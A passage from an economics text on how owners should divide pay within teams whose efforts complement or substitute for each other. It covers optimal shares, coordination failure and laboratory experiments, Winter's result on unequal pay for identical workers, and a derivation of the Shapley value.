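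The condition must hold because, if the product were larger for one member than for another, the owner could improve performance at no extra cost by moving a dollar of pay from the second to the first. But every term depends on the efforts that the contract induces, so we can use the condition to test a proposed contract but not to find the payments directly. For that, we need a specific output function.

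### Weights and elasticity

The simplest case is a Cobb-Douglas function, Y = a₁^γ₁ · a₂^γ₂ · … · aₙ^γₙ. If the disutility of effort a is a²/2 and people are risk-neutral, the best payments τᵢ are proportional to the weights γᵢ. This is because the square of each member's effort in equilibrium is proportional to weight times pay. The logarithm of Y therefore depends on the payments through ½(γ₁ log τ₁ + … + γₙ log τₙ), which for a fixed total is largest when each τᵢ is proportional to γᵢ. In the model of *Optimizing Contracts in Principal-Agent Team Production* (2024), each member's share equals their exponent, so with exponents of 0.3 and 0.2 the members get 30 and 20 per cent and the owner keeps half.

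For a constant elasticity of substitution, Y = (γ₁a₁ʳ + … + γₙaₙʳ)^(s/r), Dasaratha and colleagues find that the payments are proportional to γᵢ raised to the power 1/(1 − r). That power is the elasticity itself. For two people with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the rule divides the team's pay as follows:

| r | Elasticity | Member with weight 0.6 | Member with weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 100% | 0 |
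| 0.5 | 2 | 69% | 31% |
| approaching 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 55% | 45% |
| approaching −∞ | 0 | 50% | 50% |

With an elasticity of two, for example, the payments are in the ratio 0.36 to 0.16. The harder it is to replace one person's effort with another's, the less a difference in weight matters. When replacement is impossible, both get the same payment because neither can improve the result without the other. Returns to scale affect how much the owner pays the team in total but not how the members divide it.

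The pattern resembles that of Ray and colleagues, but the shares that maximize the owner's profit can differ greatly from those that maximize total surplus. Suppose two members exert efforts a and b, output is 51a + 49b dollars, and each member's effort costs half its square in dollars. The owner earns the most by keeping half the revenue and giving the other half to the first member alone, who then works 25.5 units. Output is 1,300 dollars, the owner earns 650, and the total surplus is 975. If the owner instead gave each member a quarter, output would be 1,250 dollars and profit 625. The total cost of effort would fall from 325 to 156 dollars because neither member would work as hard as the first did before, and the surplus would rise to 1,094. The owner would lose 25 dollars, and the members together would gain 144.

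An owner may pay identical people unequally even when their efforts simply add up. Yildirim (2023), in *Free-riding and Unequal Pay in Symmetric Teams*, considers people who search together for a single breakthrough. Someone who does little of the work can wait for the others to succeed, so each further bit of effort from that person requires a larger increase in the bonus than the last. Someone who does most of the work has hardly anyone left to wait for, and the required increases start to shrink. The owner may therefore find it cheaper to have one highly paid "leader" and several "followers" on equal, lower pay. This is more likely in small teams and when the members are patient. A planner who also counted the members' costs of effort would treat them equally. With complements, an owner may also pay identical people unequally to make sure that some of them will work even if they expect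 the others not to.

### Paying for talent or for teamwork

People differ in what they can do alone and in how much they add to the work of others. To compare the two qualities, Dasaratha and colleagues use the function

Y = Σ kᵢaᵢ + (g/2)(Σ βᵢaᵢ)²,

where kᵢ is member i's solo productivity, βᵢ is how strongly that member's effort complements the others' and g is the overall strength of the complementarity. In their numerical example there are four people. Two are soloists, with k = 0.3 and β = 0.15. The other two are collaborators, with k = 0.15 and β = 0.3. Everyone's satisfaction from money is the square root of the amount.

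When g is close to zero, each soloist gets about sixteen times as much as each collaborator. Without spillovers, centrality equals productivity, so the balance condition requires k² times the marginal value of money to be the same for everyone. With square-root satisfaction, that makes pay proportional to k⁴, and soloists are twice as productive as collaborators, so the ratio is 2⁴, or 16. At intermediate values of g, the four people get about the same, and when g is large, the collaborators get much more than the soloists. As spillovers approach the point at which extra efforts would reinforce one another without limit, solo productivity stops mattering and relative pay depends only on β.

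Dasaratha and colleagues also calculated how much profit the owner would lose by setting pay as if g were zero when it is really 3. The loss is small if the project almost never fails or if success depends only weakly on performance, but it can be most of the possible profit if success responds steeply to performance. This is a strong reason to reward people for helping others do well, provided the owner can measure these effects. Dasaratha and colleagues show that small measurement errors do little harm if spillovers are moderate, but even tiny errors can lead the owner to favour the wrong group if spillovers are strong and the team nearly splits into separate groups.

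Whole groups can also be complements, as in the modular firms of Claveria-Mayol and colleagues, where the slowest module determines output. Suppose one module is four assemblers, the other is an inspector who has to approve everything they make, and each unit of output takes one unit of effort from each module. The inspector must then work four times as hard as each assembler. If effort a costs a²/2, the inspector's last unit of effort costs four times as much as an assembler's, so the inspector needs four times an assembler's share to keep up. Claveria-Mayol and colleagues find that such bottlenecks can create large pay gaps between levels of a firm, even without differences in talent.

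### Partners with equal weight

In many teams, particular pairs of people depend on each other. Dasaratha and colleagues model such teams by giving all members the same solo productivity and representing the complementarity between members i and j by the strength Gᵢⱼ of a link. Everyone is risk-neutral, and effort a again costs a²/2. Under the best contract, the sum of a member's partners' shares, each weighted by the strength of the link, is the same for every member who gets a share. If this sum were larger for one member than for another, the first member's effort would have more effect on the rest of the team, and the owner would gain by moving pay to that member.

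This has an odd consequence. Suppose an editor, a writer and a photographer produce a magazine. The link between the editor and the writer has strength 1, and the link between the editor and the photographer has strength 0.8. The table shows the best division of a fixed total of shares as the link between the writer and the photographer gets stronger.

| Strength of the writer–photographer link | Editor | Writer | Photographer |
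|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 45% | 39% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 41% | 36% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 36% | 27% |

At 0.4, for example, each contributor's partners have a combined weight of about 0.52. For the writer this is 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.16, and for the editor it is 0.39 + 0.8 × 0.16. As the writer learns to work better with the photographer, the magazine improves, but the writer's share falls from 50 to 36 per cent. This is because the photographer has become worth paying, and the editor's partners would have too much combined weight if the writer's share stayed the same.

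Dasaratha and colleagues found the same effect in an example where the owner also chooses how much to keep. Both pay and payoff after effort costs fell for the person who had become a better partner. Such a person may avoid building working relationships that would benefit the team. The result depends on the owner being able to reset the shares, since a stronger link never makes anyone worse off if the shares stay the same.

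### Whom to pay at all

The photographer in the first row gets nothing, because the owner does better by giving all the shares to the editor and the writer. Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2023), in *Equity Pay in Networked Teams*, show that a third person should get a share only if their two links together are stronger than the link between the other two. More generally, any two people with shares must either complement each other directly or both complement a third person who has a share.

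All the shares come out of a single result, so giving one person a share dilutes the incentives of the others. This is worthwhile only if the new member's effort makes theirs more productive. When all links are equally strong, it is optimal to divide the shares equally within the largest group in which everyone complements everyone else. Each member's partners then hold half of all the shares in a group of two, two thirds in a group of three and three quarters in a group of four. If nine people each complement one coordinator but not one another, paying all ten does no better than paying the coordinator and one of the others.

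The interests of owner and members can differ sharply. In one example in the 2023 paper, people stand in a circle and each complements everyone except the person directly opposite. With ten people, the owner can give 10 per cent of the shares to each of them or 20 per cent to each of five who all complement one another. Performance is the same in both cases because each person's partners hold 80 per cent of the shares, but the smaller team bears twice the total cost of effort. If the links among those five were slightly stronger, the owner would strictly prefer the smaller team, even if the aim were success alone and not profit.

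In the model that Feldman surveys, each person either works or does not. To get everyone on a given team to work, the owner must give each member a share equal to the cost of their effort divided by their marginal contribution to the team. For Ann, Ben and Cho, whose computer game brings in 90, the marginal contributions are 90, 80 and 60. If their efforts cost 18, 16 and 12, each needs 20 per cent, and a publisher can keep 36. Without Cho the game brings in only 30, so Ann would need 60 per cent and Ben 80, a total of 140 per cent. Because their efforts are complements, bringing Cho in reduces the shares the other two need. Choosing a team becomes computationally hard when complementarity isn't just between pairs of people.

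A publisher with thirty candidates would face more than a billion possible teams. Feldman reports how well fast methods can do:

- If contributions simply add up, finding the most profitable team is already hard, but a fast method can come as close to the best profit as one likes.
- If the output function is submodular, so that each person adds less to a larger team, a fast method can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best profit, whatever the size of the team.
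- If the function is supermodular, no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction, unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard turn out to be easy (the open question of whether P equals NP).

Complements make it hard to build a team one person at a time. The group may produce nothing until its last member arrives, so the owner can't tell from its output whether the earlier choices were good.

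*Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem can be hard even with two people. If each person can choose among many separate tasks, and the tasks are complements, no fast method can guarantee any fraction of the best profit, under the same assumption about hard problems. The difficulty comes from the number of contracts that might be best, which can grow very rapidly with the number of tasks. When few contracts qualify, the paper's algorithm finds the best one quickly. These are worst-case results, and the proofs use output functions built to be difficult. An owner with ten candidates who either work or don't can check all 1,024 teams.

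### Equal shares for unequal people

Partners in law firms and medical practices often share equally although some are clearly more productive than others. *Equal Output Sharing in Teams with Heterogeneous Agents* identifies output functions for which equal sharing is best. They include sums of one logarithmic term per person and, for two-person teams, certain functions that multiply the two efforts.

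With a Cobb-Douglas function, the owner's best contract can give equal shares to people who are not equally productive. Suppose two people have the same exponent, but one gets twice as much done in an hour. That difference multiplies the team's output by the same constant however hard anyone works. It doesn't change the percentage by which output rises when either person increases their effort by a given percentage, so the best contract gives both the same share. For the same reason, the shares stay equal if one person finds the work harder than the other.

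At other elasticities, a difference in speed does affect pay. With an elasticity of two, the rule of Dasaratha and colleagues gives the faster person 67 per cent of the team's pay. With an elasticity of one half, the faster person gets only 41 per cent, because the slower one has to put in more effort to keep the two contributions in balance and needs a stronger incentive to do so. When efforts are complements, a team can therefore do best by paying the less able member more.

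Equal sharing can greatly reduce output when the conditions for it fail. *Equal-Pay Contracts* (2026) gives an example with two people whose contributions are substitutes. One of them has a very valuable task that takes great effort, and will do it only for nearly all of the proceeds. An unequal contract can produce an output of a little over 1, while equal pay produces less than 0.03 when the example's cost parameter is 0.01, and the gap has no upper limit. The result depends on that person having several tasks to choose from. If people only choose whether to work, and their efforts are not complements, Feldman reports that the owner's loss from equal pay grows very slowly with team size. For firms that must offer the same contract to everyone in a job category, Claveria-Mayol and colleagues find that when output is risky enough, the lost profit is roughly proportional to how much people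 in the category differ in their influence on colleagues.

These models assume that people care only about money and effort, and experiments suggest that this assumption makes equal sharing look worse than it is. In *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers*, Freeman, Pan and colleagues (2025) had people of differing ability work on separate tasks, where free riding should be worst. Teams that shared equally still produced more than teams whose members were paid per piece or competed for a single prize. The gain came from the less able members. Because the tasks were separate, this is evidence about motivation, not complements.

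Shares also influence who works with whom. Foucart, Tan and Zhao (2025), in *Endogenous Formation of Optimal Teams*, compared ways of rewarding people who choose their own teammates. Prizes for the best team, or for the best member of each team, led able people to team up together even when mixed teams would have produced more in total. Equal sharing led to the efficient teams but left them vulnerable to free riding. Combining team and individual rewards produced the efficient teams without that weakness.

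## When nobody works because nobody else will

Even well-chosen shares do not guarantee that anyone will work. When output is the product of everyone's efforts, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody works. If the others do nothing, output is zero however hard one person works, so that person's effort is a pure loss. Raising that person's share doesn't help, because any share of zero is zero.

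In the earlier team of three, full effort costs the members 20, 30 and 50 and earns them 24, 36 and 60. Everyone gains if all three work, but the first person spends 20 for nothing if either of the others doesn't. She should work only if the chance that both others will work is at least 20/24, or 83 per cent, and the same is true for the other two members. If the others are equally likely to work and decide independently, each must be at least about 91 per cent likely to work. In a team of ten with the same ratio of cost to pay, each of the other nine must be 98 per cent likely to work.

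In this failure, everyone would give full effort if they were certain that the others would, but the team lacks a reason for that certainty. When shares are too small, by contrast, people ease off even if they are certain that the others will give full effort, so the team needs stronger incentives.

The no-work equilibrium can disappear if each person can produce something alone. In the 2023 model of Dasaratha and colleagues, every member's effort adds a little to output even if nobody else works, and members can choose any amount of effort. Anyone with a share then does at least some work, which gives the others a reason to do more, and only one equilibrium exists. But when people must choose between doing a whole job and doing nothing, the little that one person produces alone may not make the job worthwhile. With the freight company's bonus of 55 dollars, the loaders still had a no-work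 equilibrium, even though one man could load 40 dollars' worth alone.

### Experiments on the weakest link

Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest effort sets the result, so any level of effort is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, as long as matching the others is worth the effort. Theory does not determine which level people will choose, so van Huyck, Battalio and Beil ran a laboratory experiment to find out (*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, 1990).

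Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, describes an experiment in which students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking, learned the lowest number chosen in their group, and then played again. In each round, a student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the group's lowest number, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

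The first choices varied widely, but effort soon fell, and within ten rounds 72 per cent of the students were choosing the lowest number. Van Huyck and colleagues then removed the 10-cent charge for effort, which made choosing 7 riskless. Immediately 84 per cent chose 7, and by the fifth round 96 per cent did. When the charge returned, 84 per cent were choosing 1 within five rounds. The students had evidently understood the game and had just seen almost everyone choose the highest number, but that was not enough to sustain high effort.

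Small groups did better. Among pairs who stayed together, 90 per cent of the students reached 7 within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend. A simple calculation explains much of the effect of group size. Choosing 7 instead of 1 earns 60 cents more if everyone else chooses 7 and 60 cents less if anyone chooses 1. With one partner, the risk is worth taking if the partner is more than 50 per cent likely to choose 7. With fourteen others who choose independently, each must be more than 95 per cent likely to choose 7.

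Crawford adds an explanation of why effort fell over time. Suppose people can choose only high or low effort and tend to switch to whichever has recently paid better. In a large group, one low choice makes low effort pay better for everyone, so a single lapse can start the decline. If people meet in changing pairs, high effort pays better as long as more than half choose it, so some people can choose low effort without starting a decline.

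The original evidence was thin. People in the same group influence one another and so do not count as separate observations, and Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote (2004) put the number of independent observations behind the 1990 conclusion at seven. But the effect of group size has held up. Myung and Romero (2013) and Di Girolamo and Drouvelis (2015) both report that earlier experiments typically found less successful coordination in larger groups, and Myung and Romero add that coordination also gets harder as effort becomes more costly.

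### Paying someone to go first

In *Incentives and Discrimination* (2004), the economist Eyal Winter asked how little an owner can pay a team in total and still make "everyone works" the only equilibrium. Each member either works, at a cost of c, or shirks. If k members work, the project succeeds with probability p(k), which rises with k. The owner sees only whether the project succeeds, and promises each member a payment if it does and nothing if it fails.

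Consider a member who expects j − 1 others to work. Joining them raises the probability of success from p(j − 1) to p(j), so the member will work if the payment v satisfies v · (p(j) − p(j − 1)) ≥ c. The smallest payment that will do is

vⱼ = c / (p(j) − p(j − 1)).

If each extra worker raises the probability by more than the one before, vⱼ falls as j rises. The owner can pay one member v₁, which is enough to get that member to work even if nobody else does. A second member, knowing that the first will work, will work for v₂, a third for v₃, and so on. The owner also has to add a cent to each payment to break ties, which the figures below leave out.

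No cheaper scheme gives the same guarantee. To rule out an equilibrium in which nobody works, a scheme must make somebody willing to start alone, and that person needs v₁. To rule out one in which only that person works, it must make somebody else willing to join, and that person needs v₂. The same argument applies to each additional person until everyone is working.

Suppose two people share a project that succeeds with probability 1/4 if neither works, 1/2 if one does and 1 if both do. Working costs each person c, and each is paid only if the project succeeds. If the other person doesn't work, working raises the probability of success by 1/4, so it takes a payment of 4c to make it worthwhile. If the other person does work, it raises the probability by 1/2, so a payment of 2c is enough.

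| Payments on success | Total | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 2c and 2c | 4c | both work, or neither does |
| 3c and 3c | 6c | both work, or neither does |
| 4c and 2c | 6c | both work |
| 4c and 4c | 8c | both work |

The first row shows the kind of contract that Feldman surveys, which pays each member just enough to work if all the others do. Removing the equilibrium in which nobody works costs 2c more with unequal pay and 4c more with equal pay. Whether this is worth the extra pay depends on how likely the owner thinks that equilibrium is. If success is worth 20c, paying 4c and 2c ensures that both work and makes the owner 14c. Paying 2c each makes 16c if both work but only 4c on average if neither does, so the unequal contract is better if the owner thinks there is more than a one in six chance that neither will work.

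A team without an owner can do the same with fixed shares. If the project is worth just over 6c, shares of two thirds and one third make both working the only equilibrium, whereas with equal shares there is also an equilibrium in which neither works. So the finding that equal shares often maximize the surplus depends on the members ending up in the better equilibrium.

### Different pay for identical people

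Winter's theorem is that the cheapest way to guarantee that everyone works is to pay every member a different amount, even if all are identical, exactly when the technology has increasing returns. Winter (2024), in lecture slides on the paper, defines increasing returns as each further worker raising the probability of success by more than the one before. For identical people who either work or don't, this is equivalent to their efforts being complements. If the success probabilities in the example were 1/4, 3/4 and 1, the second worker would add less than the first. The owner would have to pay each of them 4c, because either one adds only 1/4 when the other is working.

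When members are identical, the owner has no reason to prefer one over another for the larger payment, but even a slight difference between them can provide one. The slides give an example with three tasks that must all succeed. Each task always succeeds if the person responsible works, and succeeds half the time if they shirk. If the three people's costs of effort are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, the only cheapest scheme pays them 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004. The person with the lowest cost gets four times as much as the person with the highest, although everyone works and nobody could tell their work apart. A cost difference of one part in 50,000 decided the order, so large pay gaps are poor evidence of large differences in contribution.

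The guarantee becomes expensive when one person can achieve little alone. Suppose that a neglected task succeeds only one time in ten instead of half the time. With costs of 1 each, the payments become about 111, 11 and 1.1. If a neglected task always fails, the project succeeds only if everyone works, which is the work-or-shirk version of the product of efforts. In that case v₁ is infinite, because no promise of payment for success can make someone work who expects the others to shirk.

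### Talking, watching and resenting

The theorem assumes that members cannot agree on what to do. Winter shows that equal payments are optimal if they can, so that a group would abandon any outcome its members could improve on together. In the two-person example, 2c each is then enough, because each person nets c if both work and only c/2 if neither does. Talk alone may not be enough, though, because even someone who intends to shirk gains if the partner works, and so has a reason to promise to work.

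The members also have to choose without seeing what the others do. If the second person can watch the first, a payment of 2c makes the second work if and only if the first has worked. The first person then chooses between certain success and a 1/4 chance of it, so a payment of 4c/3 is enough. The total falls from 6c to 3.33c, which is less than the equal payments that left the no-work equilibrium in place. A single person who could do both tasks would do them for 2.67c. Winter finds that the saving from letting people see each other's work is general. An open office or a shared progress chart may therefore save money if people would stop working when they saw a colleague stop.

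The least realistic assumption seems to be that people don't resent unequal pay. Goerg, Kube and Zultan tested it in *Treating Equals Unequally* (2010), a laboratory experiment in Bonn. Each person in a group of three chose whether to work, which cost 90 units of experimental money. With complements, the group's output was 20, 40, 65 or 100 when none, one, two or three of them worked. With substitutes, it was 20, 55, 80 or 100. Each person received a fixed amount per unit of output. In some groups, everyone received 4. In others, the amounts were 3, 4 and 5, which add up to the same total, and were assigned at random.

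With complements, someone who expects to work alone needs at least 4.5 per unit of output, because 90/20 = 4.5. Someone who expects one other person to work needs 3.6, and someone who expects both others to work needs about 2.6. If the three are paid 5, 4 and 3, each rate exceeds the corresponding threshold, so all three should work. If each is paid 4, the rate is below the first threshold, so there are two equilibria, one in which everyone works and one in which nobody does.

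A little resentment is enough to upset this. If all three work, the person on 3 per unit gets 210 and the others get 310 and 410. If only that person shirks, they get 195 and the others get 170 and 235. Working earns that person 15 more but increases the others' combined lead by 260, so it isn't worth it for someone who minds each unit of another person's lead 6 per cent as much as losing a unit. Once that person shirks, the person on 4 also prefers to shirk if they give others' leads a weight above 11 per cent, and then the person on 5 does if their weight is above about 17 per cent. Goerg and colleagues find that nobody working becomes the only equilibrium at this last threshold, which is one-sixth.

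### What the participants did

Each group played six rounds. The results were as follows:

| Output function | Pay per unit | Decisions to work | Groups in which everyone always worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 3, 4 and 5 | 91.7% | 6 of 12 |
| Complements | 4 each | 72.2% | 3 of 11 |
| Substitutes | 3, 4 and 5 | 65.3% | 0 of 12 |

The output function clearly affected effort. With unequal pay and complements, the person on 3 worked 88.9 per cent of the time. With the same pay and substitutes, that person worked only 22.2 per cent of the time. The theory predicts low effort in this case because a third worker adds just 20 units. The difference in overall effort between the two treatments was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

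The evidence that unequal pay beats equal pay is weaker. With complements, a gap at least as large as the one over all six rounds would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time if pay made no difference. In the first round, before anyone had learned from experience, the figures were 88.9 and 78.9 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment also did not test equal pay with substitutes.

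Goerg and colleagues attribute the advantage of unequal pay to more confident expectations. People expected both of the others to work in 83 per cent of cases under unequal pay and 62 per cent under equal pay. This probably explains part of the advantage, but people did not need much confidence to work under equal pay. Someone paid 4 per unit gains by working as long as each of the others is more than about 22 per cent likely to work, a far lower threshold than the 95 per cent needed in the large groups of van Huyck and colleagues. Shirking earned such a person 10 more than working if nobody else worked, but 50 less if both others did. That so many people shirked anyway suggests causes besides pessimism, such as mistakes or anger at someone who had shirked in an earlier round.

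Resentment had little effect, even though a separate test showed that participants generally cared about fairness. But a random draw had set their pay, and the session lasted about 70 minutes. Employees may react differently when a manager chooses which of two equals gets twice as much, and when the difference lasts for years. Goerg and colleagues mention that firms can soften the inequality by basing pay on seniority. Everyone then knows who has the most at stake, and junior members can expect their turn to come.

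### Whom to favour when people differ

In *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities*, Bernstein and Winter (2010) study an organizer who wants several parties to take part in something, such as a landlord filling a shopping mall. Suppose two shops, one small and one famous, could each earn 10 elsewhere. In the mall, the small shop would gain 6 from customers the famous one attracts, but the famous shop would gain only 1 from the small one. Incentives worth 4 for the small shop and 9 for the famous shop would keep both in the mall, but neither would open first. To guarantee that both open, the landlord must give one of them the full 10. Giving it to the famous shop costs 10 + 4 = 14 in total, while giving it to the small shop costs 10 + 9 = 19.

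The landlord should therefore favour whichever store's presence matters more to the other. With many participants, Bernstein and Winter treat each pair as a match, won by the one whose presence matters more to the other, and base the incentives on the resulting ranking. They cite data on American malls in which the large "anchor" stores occupied over 58 per cent of the space but paid only 10 per cent of the rent. The data fit the theory, although a landlord might also give such stores a discount simply because they attract customers who spend money elsewhere in the mall.

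The guarantee costs the organizer less when one shop gains more from the other than it gives. If each shop gained 3.5 from the other, the total gain would still be 7, but the guarantee would cost 16.5. When the gains within every pair are equal, every order costs the same, so the theory does not determine whom to favour. In the models of Dasaratha and colleagues, where each team has only one equilibrium, the pattern of mutual links does determine the shares.

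Investors can face the same problem. *Raising Capital from Heterogeneous Investors* (Halac, Kremer and Winter, 2020) gives an example in which a project needs an unknown amount of capital, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30. One investor has 10 and another has 20, and both could earn 10 per cent safely elsewhere. The firm returns their capital if the project fails and adds a return if it succeeds. If both invest, success is certain, so each will accept 10 per cent. If only one invests, the project succeeds one time in three with the small investor's money and two times in three with the large investor's, so the small investor would need 30 per cent and the large one 15 per cent. The firm has to offer only one of them enough to invest alone, because the other will then invest for 10 per cent. Offering 30 per cent to the small investor and 10 per cent to the large one costs the firm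 3 + 2 = 5 in returns, while offering 15 per cent to the large investor and 10 per cent to the small one costs 3 + 1 = 4.

The richer investor thus gets the higher rate of return. Halac and colleagues prove that this holds for most commonly used probability distributions. The firm also gains when wealth is more unequal. If the investors had 6 and 24 instead, the guarantee would cost only 3.6. The trap arises because an investor gives up a safe return for one that depends on what the other does. It doesn't come from increasing returns, since each unit of capital in this example adds the same amount to the chance of success.

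### Changing the work instead of the pay

These results take the output function as given. Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and discrimination*, lets the firm choose it as well, provided that the project is certain to succeed if everyone works. The firm does best with a function in which, as workers join in some order, each adds the same amount to the probability of success, and it pays identical workers the same.

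A case with two workers shows why. If the first adds x to the probability of success and the second adds 1 − x, the guarantee costs c/x + c/(1 − x). This cost is smallest at x = 1/2, when each worker receives 2c. The firm then pays 4c in total, compared with 6c when the workers add 1/4 and 1/2. In general, when n workers each add 1/n, each receives nc.

In Hatakeyama's example, two consultants, Alice and Bob, have to produce an analysis and a report. The chance of success equals the completed fraction of the less complete task. If Alice does the analysis and Bob the report, each person's work is useless without the other's, so no bonus can make either of them work alone. If each does half of both tasks, one person working alone gives the project a 50 per cent chance of success, and equal bonuses of 2c remove the no-work equilibrium.

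This solution gives up the benefits of specialization, which the model leaves out by assuming that the project is equally likely to succeed however the firm divides the work. If Alice is a much better analyst than Bob, sharing both tasks will make the analysis worse. A surgeon and an anaesthetist cannot each do half of the other's job, although each can see whether the other is present.

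## The Shapley value: definition, proof and meaning

How much of the output is due to each person is a separate question from what to pay people so that they will work. Marginal contributions cannot settle it because they rarely add up to the output. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule whose shares always add up to the output. This rule, the *Shapley value*, uses only the coalition values, with the empty group given a value of zero. Game theorists call such a list of values a *cooperative game*.

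Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explained when a list of each group's value describes a situation well. The members of a group must be able to pass money freely among themselves. A group's value is defined as the amount it can be sure of whatever the others do, and this is too low if the others could hurt the group only by doing great harm to themselves.

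### The average over all orders of joining

Suppose people join a team one at a time, and each gets credit for what they add on joining. The credits add up to the output, but they depend on the order. Ann, who writes the computer game, adds 10 thousand dollars if she comes first and 90 thousand if she comes last. The Shapley value is the average of each person's credit over all possible orders. For Ann, Ben and Cho, there are six:

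| Order of joining | Ann adds | Ben adds | Cho adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cho | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Ann, Cho, Ben | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| Ben, Ann, Cho | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Ben, Cho, Ann | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Cho, Ann, Ben | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| Cho, Ben, Ann | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **40** | **30** | **20** |

The orders are imaginary. In reality, Ann probably wrote the game first and Cho marketed it last, but giving credit in that order would leave Ann with 10 and Cho with 60 just because of when each job had to be done. The Shapley value removes this effect by averaging over all the possible orders.

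With many people, it is easier to group the orders by who comes before a given person. If there are n contributors, person i receives

Σ_S [s! · (n − 1 − s)! / n!] · (v(S with i) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i, and s is the number of people in S. The fraction in square brackets is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Ann comes first in a third of the orders, after only Ben in a sixth, after only Cho in a sixth and after both in a third, so she receives 10/3 + 30/6 + 10/6 + 90/3 = 40.

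### Four axioms and a proof

Shapley's main argument for the rule was that no other rule has certain desirable properties. Game theorists usually state them as four axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the output of the whole team.
- **Symmetry.** If two people add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them, they receive the same share.
- **Null player.** Someone who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
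- **Additivity.** If the same people carry out two separate projects, each person's share of the combined output is the sum of their shares in the two projects.

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, Shapley's original list had three axioms, because one of them covered both efficiency and null players.

The proof uses group dividends, the parts of the output that appear only when a whole group is present. Ann's team has dividends of 10 for Ann, 20 for Ann and Ben, and 60 for all three, so we can treat its output as the sum of three imaginary projects, each producing its full amount if everyone in its group takes part and nothing otherwise.

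The axioms leave no choice about how to divide any of these projects. In the project worth 20, Cho adds nothing, so she receives nothing. Ann and Ben are interchangeable, so they receive equal shares, and since the shares must add up to 20, each gets 10. By additivity, each person's share of the actual output is the sum of their shares in the three projects:

| Who must take part | Amount | Ann | Ben | Cho |
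|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann and Ben | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| All three | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | **90** | **40** | **30** | **20** |

The same argument works for any team, because every list of coalition values breaks down into dividends in exactly one way. If a dividend is negative, the members of the group share the loss equally. So at most one rule can satisfy the axioms, and person i's share under it must be the sum of d(S)/|S| over all groups S that include i. Casajus and Huettner (2017) state the value in this form in *Resolution of Solutions and the Multilinear Extension of Cooperative Games*.

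Averaging what each person adds over all orders of arrival gives the same result. In a project that needs a whole group, the last member to arrive adds the entire amount, and each member is last in the same number of orders, so they get equal shares. The average also satisfies all four axioms. In every order the credits add up to the output, interchangeable people swap credits when they swap places, null players add nothing, and what someone adds to two separate projects combined is the sum of what they add to each.

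### Owen's integral

Owen showed how to calculate the Shapley value from the multilinear output function:

person i's share = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (t, t, …, t) dt.

To see why, suppose each person arrives at a random moment between 0 and 1, so that all orders of arrival are equally likely. If Ann arrives at time t, each of the others is already there with probability t, so she adds on average ∂f/∂a with t in place of the others' inputs. The integral averages this over her possible arrival times.

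For f = 10a + 20ab + 60abc, the derivative with respect to a is 10 + 20b + 60bc. Setting b and c equal to t gives 10 + 20t + 60t², and the integral from 0 to 1 is 10 + 10 + 20 = 40. For Ben, the integral of 20t + 60t² is 30, and for Cho, the integral of 60t² is 20.

The integral also shows how the rule solves the adding-up problem. The three derivatives are 10, 0 and 0 at t = 0. At t = 1, they are the marginal contributions to the full team, which add up to 230. At every t, their sum is the rate at which output grows as everyone's input rises together. Output grows from 0 to 90 as t goes from 0 to 1, so the shares must add up to 90. Wicksteed needed constant returns to scale because he used only the marginal products at the final scale of production.

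### What the rule does with complements

The Shapley value divides output that needs a whole group equally among its members, however unequal their skill or effort. If an operation is worth 10,000 dollars and neither the surgeon nor the anaesthetist can do any of it alone, each gets credit for 5,000, even if the surgeon trained for twice as long. Under Kremer's O-ring function, each of ten workers gets a tenth. In the earlier example, a firm gained about 3,650 dollars per product by replacing a 95 per cent worker with a 99 per cent worker. The better worker would get credit for only about 365 dollars of that gain, the same as each colleague. Someone's greater skill raises their share above the others' only if it also affects what smaller groups can produce.

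The same is true of effort. If Cho does half of the marketing, the 60 that needs all three people falls to 30, and the Shapley values become 30, 20 and 10. Each person loses 10, although only Cho worked less. If the team paid everyone their Shapley value, Cho would receive only a third of what her effort added. Because the rule divides the whole output, it is subject to the free riding that Holmström's theorem describes.

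Shares also depend on whether people are complements or substitutes. One of Shapley's examples has a landlord who owns a field but does not work, and peasants who work but own no land. Suppose four peasants can together harvest 100 sacks. The table compares two ways the crop might grow with the number of peasants.

| | 1 peasant | 2 | 3 | 4 | Landlord's share | Each peasant's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
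| Peasants are substitutes | 50 | 80 | 95 | 100 | 65 | 8.75 |
| Peasants are complements | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 15 |

The landlord is equally likely to take any of the five places in a random order, so the landlord's share is the average crop with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 peasants. This share is large if the first few peasants can produce most of the crop. Shapley compared this division with competitive wages, which pay every peasant what the last one adds. Those wages would be 5 sacks each in the first case. In the second they would be 40 each, or 160 in total, which the landlord could not pay.

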